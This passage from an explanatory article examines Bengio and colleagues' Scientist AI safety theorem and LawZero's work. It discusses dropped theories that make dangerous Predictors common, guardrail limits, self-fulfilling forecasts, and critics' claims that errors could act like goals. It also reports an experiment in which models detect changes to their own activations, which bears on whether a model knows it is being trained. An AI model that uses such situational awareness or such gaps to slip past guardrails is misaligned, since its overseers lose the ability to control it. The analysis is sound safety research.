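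The paper presents this as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But one error in an amortized posterior can cause many mistakes at once. A network that has dropped theory C will underestimate the danger in every situation where C matters. If a single omission caused all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction of dangerous Predictors would be 1 per cent. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors coincide with errors that are common among networks with a similar loss.

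The argument that C is small has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues expect any increase in the share of dangerous Predictors to be accidental and limited, because training contains no signal that favours them. But a GFlowNet trained on its own samples tends to drop modes, even though its loss has nothing to do with harm. If a training method tends to drop improbable theories and some of those theories are dangerous, C could be large without any hidden goal.

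Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a claim that R is small by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would disprove the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

The wider safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail for the entire deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If 25 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects added up, a 1 per cent risk would become 11 per cent. The argument also requires the prior and the data to be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to steer the posterior toward harm.

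The paper excludes several kinds of harm, including harm from misuse, adversarial queries, agents built around the Predictor, and honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or compute. Most amortization error falls into the last category. A dropped theory is harder to classify, because it can be an honest mistake and still produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers. The theorem's definition of a dangerous Predictor would cover this case, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare gives little reason to expect such omissions to be rare.

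### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues address whether an approximate posterior can be trusted when the exact one is intractable. They argue that approximation errors don't give the network an incentive to influence the world, and that errors should appear as higher loss or greater uncertainty. The first argument is reasonable, but the second depends on which queries training covers, since errors on rare queries barely affect the average loss. The paper requires a minimum share of safety-relevant queries in training, which would help, but someone still has to think of the queries that involve theory C.

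Another objection is that the network might encode information that doesn't appear in its answers. The Explainer has to write its latent statements in ordinary language, so people can inspect them and ask the Predictor about each one. Bengio and colleagues admit that this solves only part of the problem, since the network might represent some knowledge in a form that no statement expresses.

Another difficulty is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a pump fails 80 per cent of the time unless operators shut it down, which they do whenever its published failure probability is above 50 per cent. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 50 per cent prevents the failure and any other leaves its probability at 80 per cent. In such cases, the proposal lets the scaffold release the least inconsistent forecast. Here that is 50 per cent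 if inconsistency is measured in percentage points, but the pump would then fail 80 per cent of the time. The guardrail would have to block this forecast, or the designers would need a better rule for choosing one.

Critics on the forum LessWrong have raised broader doubts. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as an AI agent, and that the method for building it falls short in theory and practice. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questions the 2025 claim that Scientist AI would have no awareness of its situation and no lasting goals. The commenter argues that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as goals.

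In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They expect the Predictor to model its own outputs and their effects, so its safety no longer depends on the system being unaware of itself. The worry about errors that act like goals remains. The theorem covers such errors in principle, but only if they are as rare as Bengio and colleagues expect.

### What LawZero has built

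LawZero's research page lists three works, none of which reports a trained Predictor. Two are the 2025 research plan and the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues. The third is an experiment testing whether language models can detect changes to their internal activations. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify, often with perfect accuracy, which sentence the researchers had disturbed. The experiment is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is being trained, but it doesn't test approximate posteriors.

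The paper with the safety theorem reports no experiments either. It specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The work's funders include the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Futures.

A full Predictor would be expensive to test because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to imitate people. As a cheaper experiment, they suggest fine-tuning such a model on contextualized data with the new objective. Researchers could then check whether it distinguishes "this is true" from "someone said this", and whether its answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated. They could also run Potash's test before and after fine-tuning, with rare latent causes added, to see whether the results of the two routes move closer to each other and to the truth.
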